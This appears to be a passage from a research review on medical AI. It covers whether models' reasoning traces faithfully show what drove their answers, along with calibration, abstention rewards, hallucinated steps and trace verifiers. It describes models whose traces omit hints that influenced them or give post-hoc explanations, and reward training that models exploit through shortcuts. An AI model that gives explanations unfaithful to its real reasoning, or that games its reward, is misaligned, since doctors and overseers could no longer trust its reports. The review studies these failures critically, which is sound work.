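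Zaman and Srivastava tested this idea on three small general-purpose models, using questions from outside medicine. A hint test classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then replaced those traces with three dots. More than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% in one, so those traces had contributed something to the answer. They also found that part of a hint's influence could pass through a trace that never mentioned the hint.

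They next sampled many responses to each question to see whether the models would eventually mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for almost 90% of the questions. The two Llama models did so for less than 50%. When the hint was hidden in the prompt's metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference for any model.

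This weakens the claim that hint tests show the traces have no effect on the answer. It is less reassuring for a doctor using the model, who usually reads one trace, not sixteen. If that trace gives reasons for ciprofloxacin but omits the hint, the doctor will misunderstand why the model recommended it, whether we call the trace unfaithful or incomplete.

### Two opposite results on option position

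Afolabi and colleagues also repeated the kind of position test that had misled older models. They showed each model three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, then a question with a different correct answer. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time and were 90% to 97% accurate.

Xu and colleagues found the opposite when they shuffled the answer options for GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 32.0% on MedQA, from 69.5% to 42.5% on MedMCQA and from 86.0% to 41.0% on the MMLU questions. They interpret this as heavy reliance on option position. GPT-4o-mini is smaller and older than the three models Afolabi and colleagues tested, and shuffling options is different from planting a pattern in examples. But a fall of 27 to 45 points is hard to reconcile with another result in the same study, that meaningful edits changed only about 5% of the model's answers.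 Shuffling also had little effect on GPT-5's answers to the image questions that Gu and colleagues used.

A scoring error could produce a fall like this. If the program had compared the new answers with the old letters, it would have marked a model wrong for correctly following nitrofurantoin from E to B. However, randomly reordering four options leaves the correct one with its old letter about a quarter of the time, so this error should have lowered accuracy to about 25%, and the average was 38.5%. An error that affected only some of the questions would fit that average better.

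The model might also have memorised the answer letters from public copies of the exams. If so, it would often have repeated its original letter after the options were shuffled, whereas a model that followed the content would usually have changed letters. The published results don't include that comparison. Until someone repeats the experiment, the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about GPT-4o-mini, and even weaker about reasoning traces.

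### Can a trace serve as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning alone can't explain its decision. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning, and added manual checks for high-stakes fields. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 (40%) relied on the reasoning as an account of how the model worked, for example to diagnose its errors, compared with 21.7% of all the papers. The papers date from April 2024 to June 2025, so practice may have changed since.

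Part of Barez and colleagues' argument is that a language model processes many pieces of information in parallel and can often reach the same answer by several internal routes, but a trace has to present one route in order. They describe an experiment in which researchers examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the sum with other arithmetic features, but when asked how it had done the calculation, it described the school method of carrying the one.

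Editing experiments are also harder to interpret when a model can reach the answer in more than one way. If it can identify nitrofurantoin either by eliminating the other drugs or by recognising a familiar case, deleting the elimination may leave the answer unchanged. This would show that the model can answer without the elimination, but the elimination could still have influenced the original response.

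Some researchers reply that written reasoning becomes necessary when a task is too hard to solve in one go, because the model has to write down intermediate results and use them, as a person does in long multiplication. Barez and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest testing faithfulness task by task. Task difficulty may explain some of the weak results in medicine, because many exam questions depend on recognising a condition and recalling a fact. Written reasoning could matter much more for calculating a drug dose in several steps, but the medical studies here tested mostly multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

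Another reply is that a sound explanation is useful to a doctor even if the model reached its answer some other way. The doctor can check whether nitrofurantoin is suitable at 22 weeks without knowing how the model reached its answer. Xu and colleagues call a trace decorative if it doesn't drive the answer, but say it may still help a reader check that answer. Barez and colleagues worry that using traces this way encourages too much trust and can hide systematic errors. If a model recommends the right drug because of a pattern in its training data, its textbook explanation won't identify the patients for whom that pattern fails.

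People also invent reasons for decisions after making them. Barez and colleagues still defend demanding more of a model, because people can be cross-examined against documents and other evidence, and because researchers can inspect a model's internal activity in a way that they can't inspect a doctor's. The cross-examination argument seems weaker, because a hospital can also check a model's claims against the patient's record. That check would establish whether the claims are true, which is often what matters most for that patient, but not what the model's answers depend on, which must be known to predict how it will treat the next patient.

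They recommend that developers test a trace's faithfulness before presenting it as an explanation, but accept the continued use of traces to communicate with users and monitor models. They doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem, citing Lanham and colleagues' finding that traces became less faithful as models grew.

### Does reinforcement learning change faithfulness?

Because the reward depends on the answer, reinforcement learning could make reasoning traces more faithful on hard questions, where the model needs its reasoning. On easy questions, it could leave faithfulness unchanged or reduce it.

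No published medical study appears to run these causal tests on the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The closest comparison is between Llama 3.1 8B and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which is built on it. Xu and colleagues measured how often each model neither mentioned an edit nor changed its answer. The share was higher for HuatuoGPT-o1 by their word-matching rule (79.5% against 71.9%) but lower by their language-model judge (70.9% against 77.7%). Even a consistent difference wouldn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because HuatuoGPT-o1 was also fine-tuned on GPT-4o's traces.

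*MedAgent-R1* (2026) compares versions of a medical model that retrieves documents before answering. The overlap score between the model's sentences and the retrieved evidence was 0.31 after fine-tuning, 0.26 after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome, and 0.34 when the reward also covered faithfulness to the evidence. Rewarding only the outcome may have made the model follow its sources less closely, but similar wording doesn't show that the evidence or the reasoning trace determined the answer.

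Results from outside medicine point in different directions, partly because researchers measure different things.

| Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | How often the trace mentions a planted hint | 59% for R1, 7% for V3 |
| Small reasoning models trained with GRPO on outcomes | Unfaithful statements in traces with correct answers | More after training |
| Image-reading models before and after reinforcement learning | Share of traces that are correct and agree with the answer | Generally lower after training |

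Barez and colleagues cite the DeepSeek comparison. R1's long traces leave more room to mention a hint, and its training included more than reinforcement learning. They also describe another experiment, in which R1 acknowledged planted answers only about 39% of the time. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports the result for small models, and *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports the one for image-reading models. The image study also tested rewarding correct answers only when they came with a consistent trace, but the models learned shortcuts to that reward too.

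The question is unsettled, as illustrated by the titles of two other papers, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) and *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026). The effect of training probably depends on the task, the reward and the model's starting point.

Training can reduce the influence of the written reasoning on the answer. Med-RLVR, for example, learned to state its answer at the start of the trace. A language model writes from left to right, so the reasoning that followed could not influence that first choice.

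## Confidence and declining to answer

A reasoning trace may not show a doctor whether to trust a model's answer. The model could instead state how likely its answer is to be right. It could also decline to answer (abstain) and leave the case to a person. Both are useful only if the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and rewarding it for choosing the correct multiple-choice letter doesn't train it to do that.

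### Measuring confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. As Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, put it, predictions made with about 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Researchers sort a model's *N* answers into *M* groups by confidence, often ten, and compare the accuracy of each group *B*ₘ with its average confidence:

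$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\operatorname{acc}(B_m) - \operatorname{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no groups. It averages the squared difference between each confidence *q*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

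Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten answers | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 100% on five right answers, 20% on the other five (one right) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The model in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor can't use its confidence to choose which answers to check. With the model in the third row, a doctor could accept five answers and check the rest closely.

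### When answering pays

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including declining to answer. A model with probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected reward of *p* if it answers and 0 if it declines, so it maximizes its expected reward by always answering, even when it is guessing.

To change this, a developer can subtract a penalty *c* for a wrong answer and give a credit *a* for declining. Answering then pays only if

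$$p - c(1-p) > a \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{a+c}{1+c}$$

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right when it recommends nitrofurantoin for the pregnant woman with a bladder infection. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and no credit for declining, the threshold is 50%, so the model should answer. If the developer judges that a wrong prescription does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the penalty becomes 4 and the threshold rises to 80%. Answering would then earn 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5 on average, so the model should refer her to a doctor.

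*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis, which puts the threshold at 99%. That seems too strict as a general rule, because declining can also cause harm. If the woman waits days for an appointment, the infection may spread to her kidneys. A developer can account for a harmful delay by giving negative credit for declining. With *c* = 4 and *a* = −1, the threshold falls to 60% and the model should answer after all.

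A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to decline only if the model is allowed to decline. Zhang and colleagues tried penalizing wrong answer letters in Med-RLVR, apparently without giving the model that option, and the penalty didn't help.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, added "I don't know" to the options in MedMCQA questions and trained two small models with GRPO. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer −1, and the researchers varied the reward for declining. The thresholds in the next table come from the formula above.

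| Credit for declining | Threshold | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

With the highest credit, Qwen was right on 82% of the questions it answered, compared with 61% when it answered everything, but it left 41% of the questions unanswered. Judging by the run with the lowest credit, it would have got about three in ten of those right. The loss of correct answers looks larger in comparison with the untrained model, which answered 67.5% of all questions correctly when it couldn't decline. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

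The 65% threshold partly explains Granite's collapse. Granite was right about half the time, so if it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, its best policy was to decline every question. Jha and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Granite first on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it declined 21% of the questions, but it had barely learned which ones to decline, since its accuracy on the rest was 49%, compared with 47% originally.

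GRPO can also cause such a collapse. If seven of eight responses to a hard question are wrong and one declines, GRPO reinforces the one that declines as strongly as it would a lone correct response, whatever the size of the credit for declining, because it rescales the rewards within the group. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups like this dominate early training on abstention and can push a model into always declining. Learning stops once all eight responses decline.

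*TIAR* (2026) criticises rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for fixing the confidence threshold for answering at 50% regardless of difficulty, and instead adjusts the credit to the model's success rate. That might make training more stable. For medical use, though, a fixed threshold seems right in principle, because the confidence a doctor should require depends on the harm an error would do, not on how difficult the question is.

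### Rewarding honest confidence

A model that only learns when to decline has one threshold built in. If it states a probability, each hospital can choose its own. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). After its reasoning, the model gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of that confidence:

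$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For a recommendation with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.40.

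The reward needs the correctness term. If it were only −(*q* − *y*)², a model reporting honest confidence would receive −*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest when *p* is 0 or 1. The model could then get a perfect score by reporting zero confidence in an answer that is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a whole response this way, accuracy fell to zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a similar outcome for another model, which reached an ECE of 0.009 with 0.55% of its answers correct. Variants that also rewarded correctness kept accuracy between 63% and 68%.

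Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so low confidence was often justified.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
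| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with credit for declining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
| RLVR plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary RLVR model's ECE is almost equal to its error rate on both sets of questions. The two would be equal for a model that stated 100% confidence in every answer, and this model stated above 90% for nearly every answer. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell during training only because it gave more right answers. On the other tests, its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse.

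RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The comparison with the abstention reward is less fair. The model trained with that reward earned 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so it learned only whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%. The researchers then told it never to decline and asked for a precise confidence, which it had not been trained to give. They acknowledge that abstention rewards suit developers who mainly want a model to decline.

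Asking the ordinary RLVR model to discuss its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of RLCR's benefit came from the reward. The benefit was smaller for Qwen3 8B, a newer model, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 with ordinary RLVR and 0.23 with RLCR.

### Calibrated but still hard to use

Low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a hospital could use a model's confidence to decide which answers to accept. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, measured the share of questions a model can answer, starting with its most confident answers, before more than 5% of its answers are wrong. After RLCR training on mathematics, the model could answer only 0.8% of the questions within that limit, although it would have got 73% right by answering all of them.

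They attribute this to RLCR scoring each answer separately, which pushes confidence towards 0 or 1 and leaves little to rank the answers by. If the model gives the same high confidence to a large group of answers and 8% of them are wrong, no confidence cut-off can select a subset of that group with a lower error rate.

Their own reward compares answers across questions. It sorts a batch by confidence and finds the lowest cut-off that keeps errors within a chosen limit. Right answers above the cut-off and wrong answers below it earn a reward, as does using varied confidence values. This raised the share of mathematics questions answered at 5% error to 42.4% without changing overall accuracy. The improvement is large, but a person would still have to handle more than half of the questions.

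### Overconfidence on medical images

Much of the medical research on confidence concerns questions about images. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested eight general-purpose models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on three sets of these questions. They measured confidence by sampling 20 answers and checking how often the model gave the same one. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was right 56% of the time with 86% confidence, and the 32-billion-parameter version was right 65% of the time with 95% confidence, so the larger model was more accurate but had the same 30-point gap. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help, and overconfidence was worse on questions without answer options.

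A simple correction after training improved calibration. If a model is right on only 65% of the answers to which it gives 95% confidence, a program can display 65% instead. Byun and colleagues did this with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into expected accuracy. They applied it to the confidence that the mid-sized models stated in words, and ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.04 on questions with a closed set of answers and from 0.42 to 0.04 on open ones. But the curve keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC didn't change, and a wrong answer with high confidence still ranked above a right answer with lower confidence.

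*CARE* (Du, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) built confidence into the reward for a medical model based on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The model's confidence, *C*, was the average probability it assigned to the tokens of its answer. In addition to the usual rewards for correctness and format, the model gained *C* for a right answer and lost 0.5 × *C* for a wrong one. The next table compares the untrained model with the version that was most accurate on each kind of question. That version used reinforcement learning alone for closed questions and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning for open ones.

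| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, closed | 65.8% | 86.4% | 0.341 | 0.096 |
| SLAKE, closed | 69.0% | 86.1% | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| PathVQA, closed | 66.4% | 95.5% | 0.326 | 0.020 |
| VQA-RAD, open | 48.3% | 62.0% | 0.485 | 0.363 |
| SLAKE, open | 51.3% | 88.1% | 0.456 | 0.112 |
| PathVQA, open | 15.0% | 42.1% | 0.823 | 0.561 |

Du and colleagues' reward apparently lowered ECE because the model gave more right answers, as with ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA. They conclude that the reward brings confidence into line with correctness, but the model seems to have been almost certain of everything both before and after training. When a model is overconfident throughout, accuracy plus ECE equals its average confidence. In this study the sum lies between 0.96 and 1.00 in 23 of the 24 combinations of test and training stage, counting the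 untrained model as a stage.

The formula would encourage overconfidence. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected confidence reward is *C*(1.5*p* − 0.5), which is positive whenever *p* is above one-third. A model with a 40% chance of being right therefore maximizes its expected reward by being fully confident. The study also has no comparison model trained with the correctness reward alone, so it can't show whether the confidence term helped.

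Tang and Chen's model assigns a probability directly to each possible diagnosis or finding instead of writing its answer as text. Its accuracy was similar to that of a text-writing model with the same backbone and training images, but its calibration error was up to ten times lower. The output format may not explain all of this improvement, because the direct model also received more training signal from each image and had an extra trained component.

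### Does calibration carry over to new questions?

RLCR was less well calibrated outside its training set, with ECE rising from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on other tests. This matters for hospital use, where questions will also differ from the training set. Two studies measured the same kind of transfer with medical questions.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. The reward was log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the model's stated confidence. This also makes honest confidence optimal, but it can favour deliberate errors, even with an added reward of 1 for a correct answer, because the penalty for misplaced confidence has no limit. They avoided this problem by fixing each answer before training only the confidence. They then tested the model on MedQA without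 any medical training.

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (June 2026) used supervised fine-tuning, without a reward, to train MedGemma 4B to state its confidence on medical image questions. They ran the model on each question ten times with the real image and ten times with a black one, then repeated both with altered answer options. The target confidence in each condition was the model's share of right answers, pulled towards 50% to prevent extreme values.

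| Trained on | Tested on | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| TriviaQA | MedQA | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| TriviaQA | CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| OmniMedVQA | OmniMedVQA | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| OmniMedVQA | PMC-VQA | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| OmniMedVQA | MedXpertQA, images | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

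The MedQA result is encouraging because the model applied some of what it learned about confidence from trivia to medicine. Its MedQA accuracy stayed at about 51%, so better answers don't explain the improvement. But the same training did not improve ECE on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, and this difference could not have been predicted from the TriviaQA result.

The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones carried over less well. On MedXpertQA, Senoglu and colleagues' model was right 23% of the time both before and after training. Its ECE improved greatly because it became less confident overall, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance. A doctor would learn to distrust the model on these questions, which is useful, but would still have to check every answer.

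### Noticing that a fact is missing

Sometimes a model should decline to answer because the question doesn't give enough information. If the exam question about the pregnant woman didn't mention fever or back pain, a careful doctor would ask about them before ruling out a kidney infection. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MedQA and a private set of clinical questions from AMBOSS, a medical education company. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to remove key facts from each question and added an option to abstain.

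Human annotators checked a sample of the altered cases and judged that abstaining was the right response in 77.6% of them. The models abstained in only 13.2% of those cases, so they usually answered even when they lacked an important fact. When the models did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.4% of the time, but a model that abstained at random would have been right about 78% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 cases and only seven abstentions, which is too few to tell whether the models chose well, although Machcha and colleagues take the 71.4% as a sign that they rarely abstain without need.

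Adding the option to abstain affected the models' uncertainty more than removing facts from the questions did. Larger models and worked examples helped little, and turning on reasoning mode made Qwen models abstain slightly less often. These tests used existing models, so training on questions with missing facts might still help, as RLCR's training on incomplete paragraphs may have done.

### When every sample agrees

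A system can also estimate confidence without prompting the model to state it, by sampling several answers and declining when they disagree. This works to some extent, but samples from one model can share the same error. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 95% of the time, eight samples will all give that answer in 66% of cases.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often a model's sampled answers all agree but are wrong. They used a published system that samples eight answers from Qwen3 8B and, if the answers differ, retrieves medical documents and tries again for up to eight rounds. On MedQA, all eight answers agreed in the first round for 59% of the questions, and 100 of those 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On MedXpertQA, the answers agreed for 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

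Agreement was still some guide to accuracy, as the error rate on MedQA rose from 13.4% when the system agreed at once to 58.2% when it took four rounds. But a rule based on agreement can't separate the 100 unanimous errors from the 646 unanimous right answers.

Wang and colleagues therefore looked for other signs that a unanimous answer was wrong. They measured whether the eight explanations supported one another, since samples that share a misconception may justify it in different ways. They also had the system search for evidence against its own answer and then answer again. Across three exams, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Irrelevant documents had almost no effect, so the models were responding to the evidence. Even so, at least 73% of the wrong answers stayed the same. Together, the two signals separated right from wrong unanimous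 answers on MedQA with an AUROC of 0.685, which is useful but far from reliable.

The researchers then used questions with known answers to set a cut-off that would, with high statistical confidence, keep the error rate below 15%. The system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, or about 32% of all MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. If it had answered every unanimous question, it would have covered 59% of the exam, and 13.4% of its answers would have been wrong.

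Setting the cut-off with 875 additional unanimous questions raised the share of unanimous questions the system could answer under the same limit to 89%. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B also did better. Only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers were wrong, and the procedure let it answer nearly all of those questions.

The cut-off didn't carry over between exams. When Wang and colleagues combined MedQA with the medical part of MMLU-Pro, where unanimous answers were wrong more often, the procedure could not guarantee a cut-off at any of the error limits they tried. A hospital would have to set its own cut-off using hundreds of cases with known correct answers, and repeat the work when its mix of patients changed.

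## False statements inside the reasoning, and rewards that check the steps

Even a correct and confident answer can rest on a false statement. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the reasoning trace correctly diagnoses immature teratoma, a tumour that grows from germ cells. The fifth step cites a blood test result for alpha-fetoprotein, a tumour marker, but the case contains no such result, and later steps rely on it. The researchers planted this error, but models make similar ones by themselves.

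### How often traces contain false statements

Published error rates vary widely because researchers count different things. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses a strict standard in which annotators mark a passage as incorrect if it is medically wrong, contradicts the case, misinterprets a finding or recommends an unsuitable next step. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) reports how often models working with patient records made claims that neither the record nor medical knowledge supported.

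Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, looked for faulty habits of thought in 32 models. Each model was given twenty difficult blood cancer cases and had to request test results before making a diagnosis. The most common errors in the traces were stopping the search too early and sticking to a first impression, while invented information was rare.

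| Study | Traces | What counted as a problem | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B after distillation, on MedQA questions it got right both before and after | A factual error in a step | 37.5% of steps |
| Liu, Shu and colleagues | Fleming-R1 7B, correct MedQA answers | A serious flaw in the reasoning | 6.9% of answers |
| *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* | GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, patient records | An unsupported claim | 7.7% and 25.4% of traces |
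| Braitsch and colleagues | 17 models, blood cancer cases | A cognitive bias or process error | 8.8% of evaluations |

Only the first two rows are limited to correct answers, and they measure different things. If each step had even a 5% independent chance of containing an error, a ten-step trace would have a 40% chance of containing at least one. Many such errors would be harmless, which may be why the share of answers with a serious flaw is so much lower.

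Language models did the rating in the first three rows. A clinical expert also found many errors in a sample of the steps from Jiang and colleagues' study, so overly strict rating by the model doesn't fully explain the high rate in the first row. But no published study appears to have had doctors read a large sample of correct answers and count how many depend on a false statement.

The rates also vary between models. Braitsch and colleagues found errors in 1.7% of evaluations for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. Good traces didn't guarantee good decisions, because a trace can contain no false statements and still leave out a test that would have changed the diagnosis. Of all the evaluations, 91% passed a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning, but the most accurate of the 32 models scored only 68% overall.

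### Does reinforcement learning make models invent more?

Training that makes a model write more than a single-letter answer gives it more chances to state false medical facts. In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used language models to count the unsupported or made-up claims in responses from Qwen2.5 3B. On MedQA, the average rose from 0.69 per response before training to 1.21 after GRPO with an ordinary reward for the answer and format. It also rose on MedMCQA and MedXpertQA. Longer responses don't fully explain the increase, because the number of accurate, relevant claims on MedQA rose only from 6.38 to 6.85.

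The best evidence on unanswerable questions comes from mathematics. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, removed or changed key information in competition problems to make them unsolvable. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the solver has to identify it from the average of the rest. In the original, the list starts at 1. Without that fact, many answers are possible, but a model trained in the ordinary way assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

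Shi and colleagues trained four models with PPO on solvable problems, and all four almost stopped answering "I don't know", even though the prompt gave them that option. Shi's team then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, and rewarded only "I don't know" on those.

| Model | Declined unanswerable maths: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Declined unanswerable factual questions: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
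|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

The remedy worked well for the three larger models. It lowered their scores by at most 5 points on four tests of solvable mathematics, and by 3 to 8 points on a set of 40 competition problems. The results on factual questions are less convincing because every question in that test was unanswerable, so a model that declined to answer any of them would have scored 100%.

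Medical exam questions could have the same effect, because they nearly always have an answer. A model that invents a plausible test result to fill a gap in the case, as in the teratoma example, loses no reward if it still chooses the right letter.

### Scoring each step

One remedy is a process reward model, which scores every step of a reasoning trace instead of only the final answer. Developers can use its scores as a training reward or to choose among several answers from a reasoning model. But it learns from labeled steps, and having doctors label them is expensive.

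A cheaper method from mathematics has a model continue several times from each step, and counts the step as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can penalise a sound early step on a hard question because every continuation goes wrong later. On multiple-choice questions, the method can also count a false step as correct, because if the model guesses after that step, one of several continuations will usually hit the right letter.

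Yun and colleagues had a large language model label the steps instead, giving it the question, the correct answer and relevant medical documents. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the labels. Their model gives each of the *K* steps a score between 0 and 1, and the trace gets the score of its weakest step:

$$r_S = \min(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_K)$$

One very doubtful step is therefore enough to give a trace a low score, even if the other steps are good. The system used up to 64 traces per question and weighted their votes by these scores. It reached 79.2% on MedQA, compared with 70.9% for the original Llama. Part of that gain probably came from the voting, which tends to help even without a reward model.

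### Med-TIV, a verifier that searches

Med-PRM receives its documents once, before it starts scoring. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Med-TIV, which can search for documents while it checks a trace. Med-TIV reads a question and a trace, writes its own analysis, and sends queries to a collection of about 24 million passages from research abstracts and medical textbooks. Each query returns three passages, after which Med-TIV can search again or give its verdict. The verdict is 1 if it finds no error in the trace and 0 if it finds any.

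The verifier is itself a language model, Llama 3.1 8B in the main experiments, trained with a variant of GRPO. Its reward is the product of two terms:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} \times R_{\text{format}}$$

The first is 1 if the verdict matches the trace's label and 0 otherwise. The second is normally 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained the verifier in two rounds, each with 20,000 traces from the Med-PRM collection, half of them labelled correct. They kept only traces on which the verifier's repeated attempts earned different rewards.

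Zhang, Wang and colleagues call these labels human-annotated, but Yun and colleagues designed their collection to avoid the cost of human labelling. The trace labels probably record whether the final answer matched the exam key. If so, a trace with a false step but the correct final answer is labelled error-free, and the verifier can earn its reward by solving the question itself and comparing answers.

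In the published example, a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer develops ringing in his ears after chemotherapy, and the question is how the responsible drug fights cancer. The trace attributes the ringing to taxanes, which act on the cell's internal scaffolding. The verifier identifies cisplatin as the likely cause because it is standard treatment for this cancer, then searches for its side effects and confirms that it damages hearing. It concludes that the answer should be the cross-linking of DNA and correctly rejects the trace. But it also wrongly dismisses free radicals as not commonly associated with hearing damage, although researchers generally think they are a main cause of the damage from cisplatin.

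The system chooses an answer by sampling up to 32 traces from another model, discarding those the verifier rejects, and taking a majority vote among the rest.

| Model that writes the traces | MedQA, one trace | Plain majority vote | Vote after Med-TIV's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| AlphaMed, 7B | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% |

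The filter improved on plain voting by almost 9 points for the weakest model, but by only 1.4 and 0.7 points for the other two. All three ended up between 75% and 76%, which suggests that the verifier's medical knowledge sets the limit. In a separate comparison, a verifier trained with search did only about one point better than one trained without it. These scores all measure the chosen answers, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues don't report how often the verifier's verdicts were right.

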